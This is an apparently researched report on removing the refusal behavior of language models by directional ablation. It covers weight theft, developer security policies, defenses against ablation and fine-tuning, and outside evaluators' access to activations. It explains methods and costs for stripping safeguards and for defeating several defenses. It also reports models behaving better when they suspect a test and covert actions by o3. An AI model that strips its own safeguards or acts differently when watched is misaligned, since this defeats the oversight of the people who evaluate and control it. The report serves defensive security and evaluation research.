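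Deliberately harmful training may work in more than one way. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) compared two such attacks on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, one using openly harmful examples and the other training the model to adopt a different identity. It split refusal into detecting that a request is harmful, starting a refusal and completing it, and found that the two attacks impair this process through different mechanisms. Damage to detection would resemble ablation, because it would weaken the signal that a request is harmful. Damage to the later stages could leave that signal in place but stop it from producing a refusal, and so bypass the direction. The comparison covers only one model, from 2023, so it can't show which mechanism is more common today.

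*RefusalGuard* (2026) treats refusal as a region of activation space, like the cones of Wollschläger and colleagues. It considers whether fine-tuning moves harmful requests out of that region or changes the region itself. Either could happen because the adjustments that teach the new task overlap with the directions that control refusal.

Xu and Sheng's measurements suggest that attacks on safety training change the refusal direction but don't fully erase it. In two models altered to break their safety training, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the original, lower than in any of the ordinary fine-tuned versions.

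## What a thief of model weights gains from directional ablation

An outsider can perform directional ablation on a closed model once they have its weights. By then the provider's outer safeguards no longer apply, and fine-tuning would also remove the refusals, so ablation adds less than one might expect.

### The model after theft

A stolen copy runs on the thief's computers, so the provider can't screen requests with a classifier, log them, ban the thief's account, or correct or withdraw the copy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists four kinds of protection, of which only model alignment is in the weights. The other three are sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

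Theft removes the most protection when a developer relies heavily on safeguards outside the model. Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights, a thief who took the Fable file would get the full cyber capabilities of Mythos, with only the refusal behavior trained into the weights still in place.

Apart from refusal, the thief faces few obstacles. In its study of how to secure model weights, the research organization RAND (2024) lists two further requirements for using a stolen model freely. One is computing power, which it priced at under $0.005 per thousand tokens. The other is knowledge of the architecture, the arrangement of the model's layers, which a thief might work out from the weights. The thief avoids the cost of training, for which RAND cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures are for older models, but training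 a model still costs far more than running it.

A stolen copy loses value over time. It gets none of the developer's later improvements, and its lead over models that anyone can download shrinks as new ones come out.

### What ablation adds to fine-tuning

A thief could already remove refusal by fine-tuning the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Directional ablation needs no such examples and uses somewhat less computing.

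The computing difference comes from gradients. To run a model, the computer typically holds each weight in 2 bytes of memory. Ordinary full fine-tuning also stores a gradient for each weight, a more precise copy of the weight, and two running averages that control the size of each adjustment:

running: 2 bytes per weight

full fine-tuning: 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes per weight

A model with a trillion weights would need about 2 terabytes of memory to run and 16 to fine-tune in this way, before counting activations. Ablation needs little more than the 2 terabytes, which the thief must have anyway to use the model. However, some kinds of fine-tuning avoid much of the extra memory. Low-rank adaptation, for example, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, so most of the extra memory is needed only for the added weights.

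A rough calculation with RAND's price shows how cheap ablation is. Suppose a model has 80 layers and the thief takes candidate directions at five tokens in each, for 400 candidates. Testing each candidate the way Arditi and colleagues did takes about 96 short runs, in three sets of 32. At 50 tokens per run:

400 × 96 × 50 = 1.92 million tokens, or about $10

Directional ablation costs less than fine-tuning, but a group that can steal a frontier model and pay to run it can almost certainly afford fine-tuning too. The savings would matter more to hobbyists if the thief posted the weights online, but only one person would have to remove the refusals and share the edited weights, and that person could use either method.

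In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues concluded that publishing their method introduced no new risk, and they gave two reasons. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning on malicious examples cheaply undoes safety training. Also, every chat model they tested had a public base model, the version from before safety training, so people could already download a model that had never learned to refuse.

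The point about base models does not apply to closed models such as Claude and GPT. Their developers keep the base versions private, so a thief who took only the finished model would have no base model to use instead. The point is fairly weak for open models too, because a base model continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions or carry out long tasks. An ablated chat model keeps most of what it learned from that training, so it is usually more useful to an attacker.

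The point about fine-tuning does apply to stolen weights, and it is enough to support their conclusion, because anyone who can edit a stolen model's weights can also train them. Publishing the method therefore only gave a potential thief a cheaper way to do something already possible, and people without the weights can't apply it to a closed model. Ablation would give a thief a new ability if developers found a kind of safety training that withstood fine-tuning but not ablation.

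Ablation may also be less effective than fine-tuning on some models, such as the two that still refused about 40% of harmful prompts after Young's edits. A thief who got a similar result could also fine-tune the edited model.

### Known leaks and hidden thefts

Since anyone with the weights can easily remove refusal, most of the protection has to come from keeping the weights secure. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Meta had distributed LLaMA to approved researchers in 2023 before the weights appeared online. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a Mistral model.

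Both models leaked after the developer had given copies to outsiders. A company's own network security does little to protect copies held elsewhere. Each additional holder is another possible source of a leak, which is one reason to let outside researchers work through an API or on site rather than send them the weights.

Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that advanced attackers could take model weights without anyone knowing. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Public reports are therefore a poor guide to whether states have stolen weights, or how often.

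### RAND's security levels

RAND's study gave companies and governments a common scale for measuring protection against weight theft. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, from social engineering to armed break-ins, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each security level (SL) on the scale is the protection needed against one class, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

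| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights on servers only, logs of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, approval by more than one person |
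| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, hardware protection of weights in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

The limits on data rates at SL4 take advantage of the size of the weights. At one gigabit per second, 2 terabytes would leave a data center in under four and a half hours:

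(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) / (10⁹ bits per second) = 16,000 seconds

At one megabyte per second, the same transfer would take 23 days, which gives the company far more time to notice. Some of the experts considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously hamper legitimate users.

The scale rests on expert judgment, not on measurements of which defenses have worked. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their views on the higher levels ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

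Some companies may have been well short of that. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights published by the research organization FAR.AI, said weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops. Any company where that was true would not have met even SL2.

People have since started to work out what the top level would require. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first revision of a standard for AI data centers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach that level. Nevo also expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. Because RAND defined its levels by the attackers they stop, a company might then have to add defenses to stay at the same level.

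### How developers tie security to capability

The more capable a model is, the more a thief gains by removing its refusals. Developers' safety policies therefore call for stronger protection of more capable models, though some developers commit to this more firmly than others.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version, 3.4, took effect in July, sets out what Anthropic plans to do at several capability thresholds and what it recommends for the whole industry. The lowest weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, the industry recommendation includes precautions against opportunistic theft. Anthropic expects to follow this recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

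The next threshold is a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. For such a model, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights, including an ablated copy. This would probably mean security roughly in line with SL4. Anthropic's own plan is weaker. The company promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, which it calls ASL-3, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

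For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic again recommends roughly SL4 and controls on insiders, including the chief executive. Its own plan includes research projects that aim for unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers.

Earlier versions of the policy had stricter written commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the company now promises only to make a good argument and then judges for itself whether it is good.

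The current policy partly answers this objection. Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report if the report covers models past the AI research threshold and Anthropic has withheld important details from the public version. Anthropic also says it will delay development if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case for safety. But the reviewers can't stop a release, and Anthropic decides whether it has a clear lead.

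Another disputable choice was Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop. It reasoned that the weapons risk at that level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely usable jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft was. LLaMA's history weakens this argument somewhat, because one leak can make a model available to everyone. But far fewer people could run a frontier model than could type a jailbreak into a chat window.

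Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy page ASL-3 measures that it planned in October 2024. Employees would get only temporary access to weights, after approval by others, and researchers would use tools that give no direct access. The company would also plant fake weights as bait to expose intruders.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The stricter rule makes sense for theft, since a thief can take a model that the company never intended to release. It now applies to Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) identifies as the company's first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls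 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company meets its legal obligations. The protections it lists for unreleased weights include encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval of access by several people. The document is also OpenAI's public summary under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which covers cybersecurity and the assessment of severe risks. The duties it describes apply to models that EU law classes as posing "systemic risk". European rules therefore also make protection depend on the kind of model, but with a much coarser division than RAND's five levels.

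### Copying through outputs

Securing the weights file does not prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs so that it learns to answer similarly. Distillation is common and often legitimate, as when a company makes a smaller version of its own model. RAND still lists it among the 38 ways to steal weights because it can reproduce much of the original model's behavior.

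In September 2026, the US NSA, FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. According to MeriTalk, it accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. In a passage that CyberScoop quotes, the agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The number of tokens alone doesn't show how much of any model's ability came from copying.

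A distiller gets much less than a thief of weights. The provider's safeguards keep working during the copying, so the distiller can collect only the answers that get past refusal and the classifiers, and the provider can close accounts it detects. In an April memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts to avoid detection and jailbreaks to extract capabilities. Providers have less control over conversations that a distiller buys from third parties, and Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route harder to stop than direct attacks.

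Distillation produces a new model whose weights the distiller holds from the start. Whether that model refuses harmful requests depends on the distiller's training as well as the original's. RTTNews' *Concerns Raised Over AI Model Theft Campaigns Linked To China* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the April memo, warned that distillation can strip out safeguards. A distiller who leaves refusals out of the training examples may have little refusal behavior left to ablate. If the new model does refuse, the distiller can ablate or fine-tune it without needing the original. If the distiller publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can do the same.

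## Safeguards meant to survive possession of the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without any of the safeguards outside it, so some researchers have tried to make the safeguards in the weights harder to remove. Most of this work is about open-weight models, but developers of closed models have the same problem if their weights are stolen.

### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

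The most direct defense is to simulate the attack during training. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) did this with a method they call ReFAT, described in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction was removed from their activations, so the models had to learn to refuse on some other basis. The direction shifts as the weights change, so they recomputed it every four training steps. They also trained on ordinary requests with helpful answers to keep the models useful.

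Attack success is the share of harmful requests that an attacked model answers harmfully, according to automated judges. Under ablation, ReFAT cut attack success from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama-3-8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma-7B. Training Llama on the same refusals without the simulated attack lowered its attack success only to 50.8%. ReFAT takes about 50% more runs of the model than ordinary fine-tuning. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell only from 65.9 to 65.2.

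ReFAT did much worse against an attacker who searches for good settings. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) tested a publicly released ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B in *Decoy Direction Optimization*. Standard ablation succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% on the undefended model. But Heretic, a free tool that searches for the best ablation settings, succeeded 85.3% of the time, compared with 88.7% on the undefended model. The ReFAT version also answered 60.4% of harmless requests that sound harmful, down from 94.8%. Figures from the two papers are not directly comparable, because they used different requests and slightly different forms of ablation. Ablation succeeded on undefended Llama-3-8B 53% of the time in one paper and 85% in the other.

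Another defense changes how models phrase refusals. Ordinary refusals are short and open with the same few words, and Labunets suggested that this is why one direction can control them. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trains models to explain the problem at length before declining, which spreads the refusal signal over many tokens. Young reports that ablation then reduced refusal by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models. This evidence is thin because the test covered only one form of ablation and three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

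### Spoiling the attacker's estimate

Ablation depends on the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction, usually a difference between two averages. A defender can try to make this estimate wrong.

Muhamed and colleagues do this with decoys. They pick neurons that contribute little to the model's output and rewrite them so that harmful requests make them add a large signal to the residual stream, at right angles to the refusal direction. The attacker's subtraction then picks up mostly the decoy. Take the earlier toy direction r = (0.6, 0.8), with a difference between the averages of (3, 4), which has length 5. Suppose the decoy adds (−40, 30) on harmful requests. The attacker now measures

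(3, 4) + (−40, 30) = (−37, 34)

which has length 50.2. Its cosine similarity with r is 5 / 50.2, or about 0.10, whereas without the decoy it would be 1. Muhamed and colleagues prove a more general version of this: the stronger the decoy, the less the attacker's chosen direction can overlap with refusal. The proof doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse after the attack, so the experiments matter more.

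On Llama-3-8B, decoys cut the success of standard ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%. Heretic's best result in 200 attempts fell from 88.7% to 18%. Each run of the method takes about two minutes on one GPU. The decoys were much less effective against an attacker who repeatedly removed a direction and estimated a new one, up to eight times. Attack success reached 65% even against a version with more varied decoys, compared with 58% against the best of the other defenses in that test.

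Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't fine-tune the model and has no copy from before the decoys were added. But a thief might fine-tune the model or steal an earlier copy. The developer adds decoys to a finished model, so an unprotected copy exists at some point, and someone with access to the company's systems could take it.

INSEP, which researchers at J.P. Morgan published in November 2026, weakens the real signal instead of hiding it behind a stronger one. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, fine-tune a model until harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction. They measure how far each request's activations extend along that direction and compute

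separability = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

If the means are 8 and 2 and both variances are 1, separability is (8 − 2)² / (1 + 1) = 18. If training moves the means to 5.1 and 4.9, separability falls to (5.1 − 4.9)² / (1 + 1) = 0.02. At each step, an algorithm picks the requests that are still easiest to separate, and training concentrates on those. The rest of the training objective preserves the model's original refusals and helpful answers.

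The model can still refuse after INSEP because INSEP removes the difference between harmful and harmless requests only along the direction that ablation estimates, and the model can still distinguish them in other ways. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, a random harmful request originally scored higher along the refusal direction than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After INSEP, this fell to 48.8%, about the same as guessing. A different direction still separated the two groups 99.9% of the time, but removing that direction did not make the model comply either.

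### How the defenses compare

Brugere and colleagues compared seven defenses under five attacks on eight open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks, including Heretic, edit the weights. The fifth, prefilling, supplies the opening words of a compliant answer and makes the model continue from there. An automated classifier rated harm from 0 to 1.

A broken model can get a low harm rating because it never gives a usable answer. Brugere and colleagues therefore combined harm with measures of usefulness:

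score = (1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and the share of harmless requests not refused) × (share of MMLU accuracy kept, at most 1)

On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, INSEP had an average harm of 0.075, its lowest usefulness measure was 0.936, and it kept all of the model's MMLU accuracy. Its score was (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1, or about 0.87. The table gives averages over eight models, except for AMRA, whose averages cover seven.

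| Defense | Approach | Harm | Score | Score under the most harmful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | Makes harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation rerouting | Redirects the internal states behind harmful answers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | Simulates ablation during training | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | Trains against disturbances to activations | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
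| Booster | Trains against harmful fine-tuning | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| No defense | | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | Trains refusal with the direction removed | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | Replaces the refusal signal with random aliases | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP had the highest average score on all eight models. The defenses with the next lowest harm often reduced it by damaging the model. One model refused 86% of harmless requests after latent adversarial training, and with AMRA, only 17% of another model's answers addressed the question.

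ReFAT did worse than no defense, which is hard to reconcile with its original results. Brugere and colleagues retrained it with its published default settings, mostly on models that Yu and colleagues had not used. ReFAT may need tuning for each model, but the results also suggest that its protection is fragile.

INSEP has drawbacks too. It made Phi-4 refuse about 22% of harmless requests chosen to sound harmful, while no undefended model refused more than about 10%. Its standard version also protects only the last token of the prompt. When the attacker could choose among the last five tokens, the worst harm on the one-billion-parameter Llama was 0.33, compared with 0.80 with no defense. Protecting all five tokens lowered this to 0.13 but took 500 training steps instead of 150.

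These results come from INSEP's own developers, and the attacks used mostly the same public collections of requests as INSEP's training. That overlap may not matter much, since harm stayed at 0.033 on the small Llama when the attacker estimated the direction from a separate collection. Brugere and colleagues left a bigger gap by not testing an attacker who searches step by step for a new direction in the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did in undefended models. Young says defenses built around the refusal direction also need testing against methods such as ARA, which doesn't estimate that direction.

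### Training against harmful fine-tuning

None of these defenses would stop a thief who fine-tunes the model. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the small Llama had a harm rating of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defense. All seven defenses were within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four did worse. INSEP fails here because it spoils an estimate of the refusal direction that fine-tuning doesn't use.

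Other researchers have designed defenses against fine-tuning itself. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning during safety training, then adjusts the original weights so that the model would still tend to refuse afterwards. SEAM trains the weights so that changes that make harmful answers more likely also make ordinary answers worse, with the aim of making harmful fine-tuning destroy the model.

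In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested ablation on models with safeguards meant to survive possession of the weights. In their May 2026 results for Llama-3.1-8B, ablation succeeded on 79% to 98% of harmful requests, compared with 99% for the undefended model. The success rate was 98% against the SEAM defense and 83% against TAR.

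These defenses fail against ablation because they only control what happens when someone trains the model. Ablation edits the weights without any training, so it doesn't trigger SEAM's self-destruction, and TAR's training didn't include it. The weights still contain the harmful knowledge and a refusal direction that ablation can remove.

However, the success rates overstate what one edited model would do, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 edits and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. In another experiment on the same base model, they also chose a single edit in advance. That edit succeeded on 58% of requests with SEAM and 6% with TAR, compared with 73% and 26% for the full set of edits. TAR therefore gave real protection in that experiment. It is unclear why the full set reached only 26% there but 83% in the first experiment, though the two experiments used different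 judges and test requests. TAR also made the model less capable, lowering its MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 47.4%.

Combining defenses helps somewhat. Kuo and colleagues developed ART, which simulates ablation during training. ART alone lowered the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65%, but harmful fine-tuning still succeeded about 77% of the time. With TAR added, ablation succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%. The 67% matters more because a thief can use whichever attack works better.

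### Compliance and capability

A model that stops refusing may still be unable to do what the user wants. Young illustrates this with results from *Ablating Safety* (David and Gervais, 2026), where ablation raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised a security-task score only from 0.46 to 0.50. *Ablating Safety* tested three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 30 defensive security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and 10 requests for misuse.

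These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The models had refused only 17% of the security tasks before ablation, so removing refusals had little room to improve their scores. The misuse figure covers 30 answers, of which about 3 were unsafe before ablation and 14 after. An answer counted as unsafe if it didn't refuse and contained procedural language, even if the procedure wouldn't have worked. The security tasks used different prompts, so their scores can't show whether the unsafe answers were useful.

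Fine-tuning had a much larger effect on the security score. A small adapter trained on 240 examples of authorized security work raised it to 0.87. The original score was therefore not a fixed limit on what these models could do, and an attacker with suitable examples may be able to teach them skills that ablation can't provide.

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked three coding models to rewrite safe Python programs so that they contained a common database vulnerability. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, refused every time, while the smallest, with 3 billion, almost never did. Ablation brought refusal to zero or nearly zero in all three. The largest model then succeeded in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on the source of the programs, but the smallest succeeded in only 25% to 48% because it often couldn't do the task.

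This evidence comes from one narrow task in one model family, but it supports the assumption behind developers' security policies that a thief gains more from a more capable model.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Ablation only removes something from a model's weights, so it can't supply knowledge the model never learned, such as how to grow a pathogen. Developers could therefore filter dangerous material out of the training data.

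For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed text relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted learning the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas 100 steps were enough to defeat the refusal defenses. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool, so a thief who already has the right documents could get around the filtering.

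Removing knowledge after training is less reliable. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining, so the information must still have been in the weights.

Developers could also confine dangerous knowledge to particular weights, then delete those weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia so that text about biology mainly changed one designated part of the model. After they deleted that part, relearning biology took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as after a standard unlearning method. A developer could keep a copy of the deleted weights for approved users, but would have to store it separately, since a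 thief who took both parts could reassemble the model.

Filtering training data probably works better for biological weapons than for hacking. Weapons work depends partly on specialized facts that a filter can find, while hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. A company that wants to sell a strong coding model can't remove that skill, so it would still have to rely on refusals and on keeping the weights secure.

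### Frontier-scale and closed models

None of these papers reports a test on a closed model such as Claude or GPT, or on an open model of similar scale. The main experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters. The developer of a closed model could apply any of the refusal defenses, because they require only access to the weights and some training or editing. Filtering is a bigger commitment because the developer must decide what to leave out of the training data before training starts.

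Results from small models are a poor guide to how well filtering would work on frontier models, which may be better at filling gaps from related knowledge or at using documents that an attacker supplies. The unwanted refusals that the refusal defenses cause could matter as much as the protection, because every customer would face them, while the defenses would help only if someone stole the weights.

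## Research programs that give outsiders access to activations

People outside a company usually test its closed models through text alone. Some now want access to activations too, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. Depending on which operations the developer allows, this access could also let them carry out directional ablation while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

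### Why evaluators want to see inside

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need access to more than a model's text. Apollo tests models for deception, and wrote the paper with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. The paper argues that recent models can often tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, and may behave better when they suspect a test. Apollo wants evaluators to assume that this affects every black-box result.

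A model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it generates before answering, sometimes includes a suspicion that it is being tested. Apollo and OpenAI edited this text in OpenAI's o3 to see whether the suspicion affected the model's behavior. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such reasoning, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

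A model may also recognize a test without writing anything about it. Apollo cites an analysis in which Anthropic found unwritten signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written signs. Anthropic looked for the unwritten signs with probes and a tool that translates activations into text. These tools make mistakes, so the 6.5% is an estimate, but evaluators who see only text can't make such an estimate. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 also showed significant evaluation awareness that it did not always put into words.

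Apollo asks for raw chains of thought, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards as a minimum. It also wants activations by default wherever evaluators have reason to suspect evaluation awareness or deliberate underperformance. If a developer's own testers can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. Apollo would benefit from deeper access because it tests models for the leading companies, but much of its evidence comes from results that those companies published.

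### How Anthropic steered Claude Mythos Preview

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs. Anthropic used steering to see how Mythos Preview would behave if it were less aware of being tested. The company made three vectors from pairs of prompts. One set of pairs contrasted an agent that recognizes a test with one that doesn't, another contrasted monitored with unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that behaves differently when unobserved.

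For each vector, Anthropic recorded activations on both kinds of prompt and subtracted one set from the other. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in nearly the same way, using harmful and harmless requests.

Anthropic then subtracted each vector at every layer while the model ran. It used a strength of 0.1, meaning that each subtracted vector was a tenth of the average length of activation vectors in the middle layer. This was about the strongest setting that rarely produced garbled or strange output.

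Steering of this kind subtracts a fixed amount, whereas ablation removes however much is there. Take the earlier toy direction r = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (5, 10), which has length 11.2 and extends 11 along r. Subtracting a tenth of that length gives

(5, 10) − 1.12 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.33, 9.10)

which still extends 9.88 along r. Ablation would reduce this to zero. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, any one direction usually accounts for a much smaller share of the vector's length, so the same subtraction could cancel that component or even reverse it.

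When steered, Mythos Preview less often mentioned being tested, and it misbehaved moderately more in automated audits. The largest increase was in cooperation with human misuse. Deception scores rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

Anthropic also steered with vectors from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, to check whether any disturbance would have had this effect. These control vectors had smaller or insignificant effects, but this doesn't show what the main vectors contained. The main vectors could have included some of the caution that makes a model refuse, which would also explain why cooperation with misuse rose most. Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of the model, so the exact figures may not apply to the final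 one.

The experiment is good evidence that a developer can change a closed frontier model's activations during large-scale testing. Anthropic had already altered Claude's activations for a public demonstration in 2024. The company wrote in *Golden Gate Claude* that the same techniques could change the strength of features related to dangerous code, criminal activity or deception.

According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic also said in the launch documentation for Claude Fable 5, a commercial model, that it might use steering vectors, among other methods, to make the model less helpful for building highly capable AI, without notifying the user. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic changed this within 48 hours of a strongly negative reaction and now visibly switches such requests to a weaker model. The technology for steering therefore exists, and outsiders lack access mainly because developers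 haven't granted it.

### What each permission allows

A developer can allow some operations on activations and block others. The table shows what each permission by itself would let someone do about refusal.

| Permission | Find a refusal direction | Ablate it for a session | Leave with a model that does not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run fixed probes | No | No | No |
| Export activations | Yes, but without confirming that it controls refusal | No | No |
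| Add or remove any direction during a run | Only by trial and error | Yes, with a direction for that model | No |
| Save an altered model on the developer's servers | No | Yes, if the allowed changes include ablation, and again in later sessions | No |
| Download an altered model | Yes, from the downloaded weights | Yes | Yes |

Fixed probes are the safest option because the developer chooses what they measure. A simple probe multiplies each entry of an activation vector by a weight and adds the results, so the evaluator gets one score for each vector. This protection disappears if evaluators can choose the weights. For the activation (5, 10), a probe with weights (1, 0) returns 5 and one with weights (0, 1) returns 10, which reveals the whole vector. In a model with 8,192 entries per vector, 8,192 such probes would do the same.

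Letting evaluators keep the probes they train can also reveal a refusal direction, because the weights of a probe trained to separate harmful from harmless requests are a candidate for that direction.

A research program could give outsiders narrow or broad permission to change activations. In 2024, Anthropic invited developers to apply for a Beta Steering API that let them adjust "a subset of Claude's internal features". A provider that offers a fixed set of features like this can leave out those that affect refusal. If evaluators can submit any vector and also read activations, they can carry out the full method of Arditi and colleagues. The model would then stop refusing for the session, though the provider could keep its classifiers on.

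Saving the altered model on those servers makes the change available later. The developer can also store just the direction and apply it again, without keeping a second copy of the weights. The evaluator has to take the weights to leave with a model that doesn't refuse.

### Why limits on outgoing data do not stop a direction

A refusal direction takes up very little space. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, a direction in a model of width 8,192 takes

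8,192 × 2 bytes = 16,384 bytes, or about 16 kilobytes

while the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

The weights are about 8.5 million times larger. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) gives a comparable figure of about 1 terabyte for a bigger model with 530 billion parameters.

Suppose a developer lets evaluators take out 1 gigabyte a day. Copying the weights would take 140 days, but the daily allowance would hold about 61,000 directions. Even the raw data for finding a direction isn't very large. With 256 requests, 80 layers and five tokens per request, the recorded activations come to

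256 × 80 × 5 × 16,384 bytes = 1.68 gigabytes

If the evaluator averages the activations on the developer's servers, they only need to export the 400 candidate directions, which take up about 6.6 megabytes. A limit on outgoing data that would make weight theft very slow would therefore not stop someone from taking a refusal direction.

Someone can't use a model's refusal direction to remove its safety behavior unless they can change that model's activations or weights, and the direction doesn't carry over directly to an unrelated model. Someone who stole the weights wouldn't need to be given the direction, since they could compute it themselves. Developers have more reason to limit bulk exports of activations, which could help someone reverse engineer the model.

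### How controls on researchers compare

In a secure room, evaluators work on the developer's premises with equipment that can't send data out. Apollo Research has suggested secure rooms for access to weights, along with software that runs algorithms on a model's internals without letting evaluators copy those internals. A secure room can keep weights and directions from leaving. An evaluator can still ablate refusal inside the room, but the altered model stays there.

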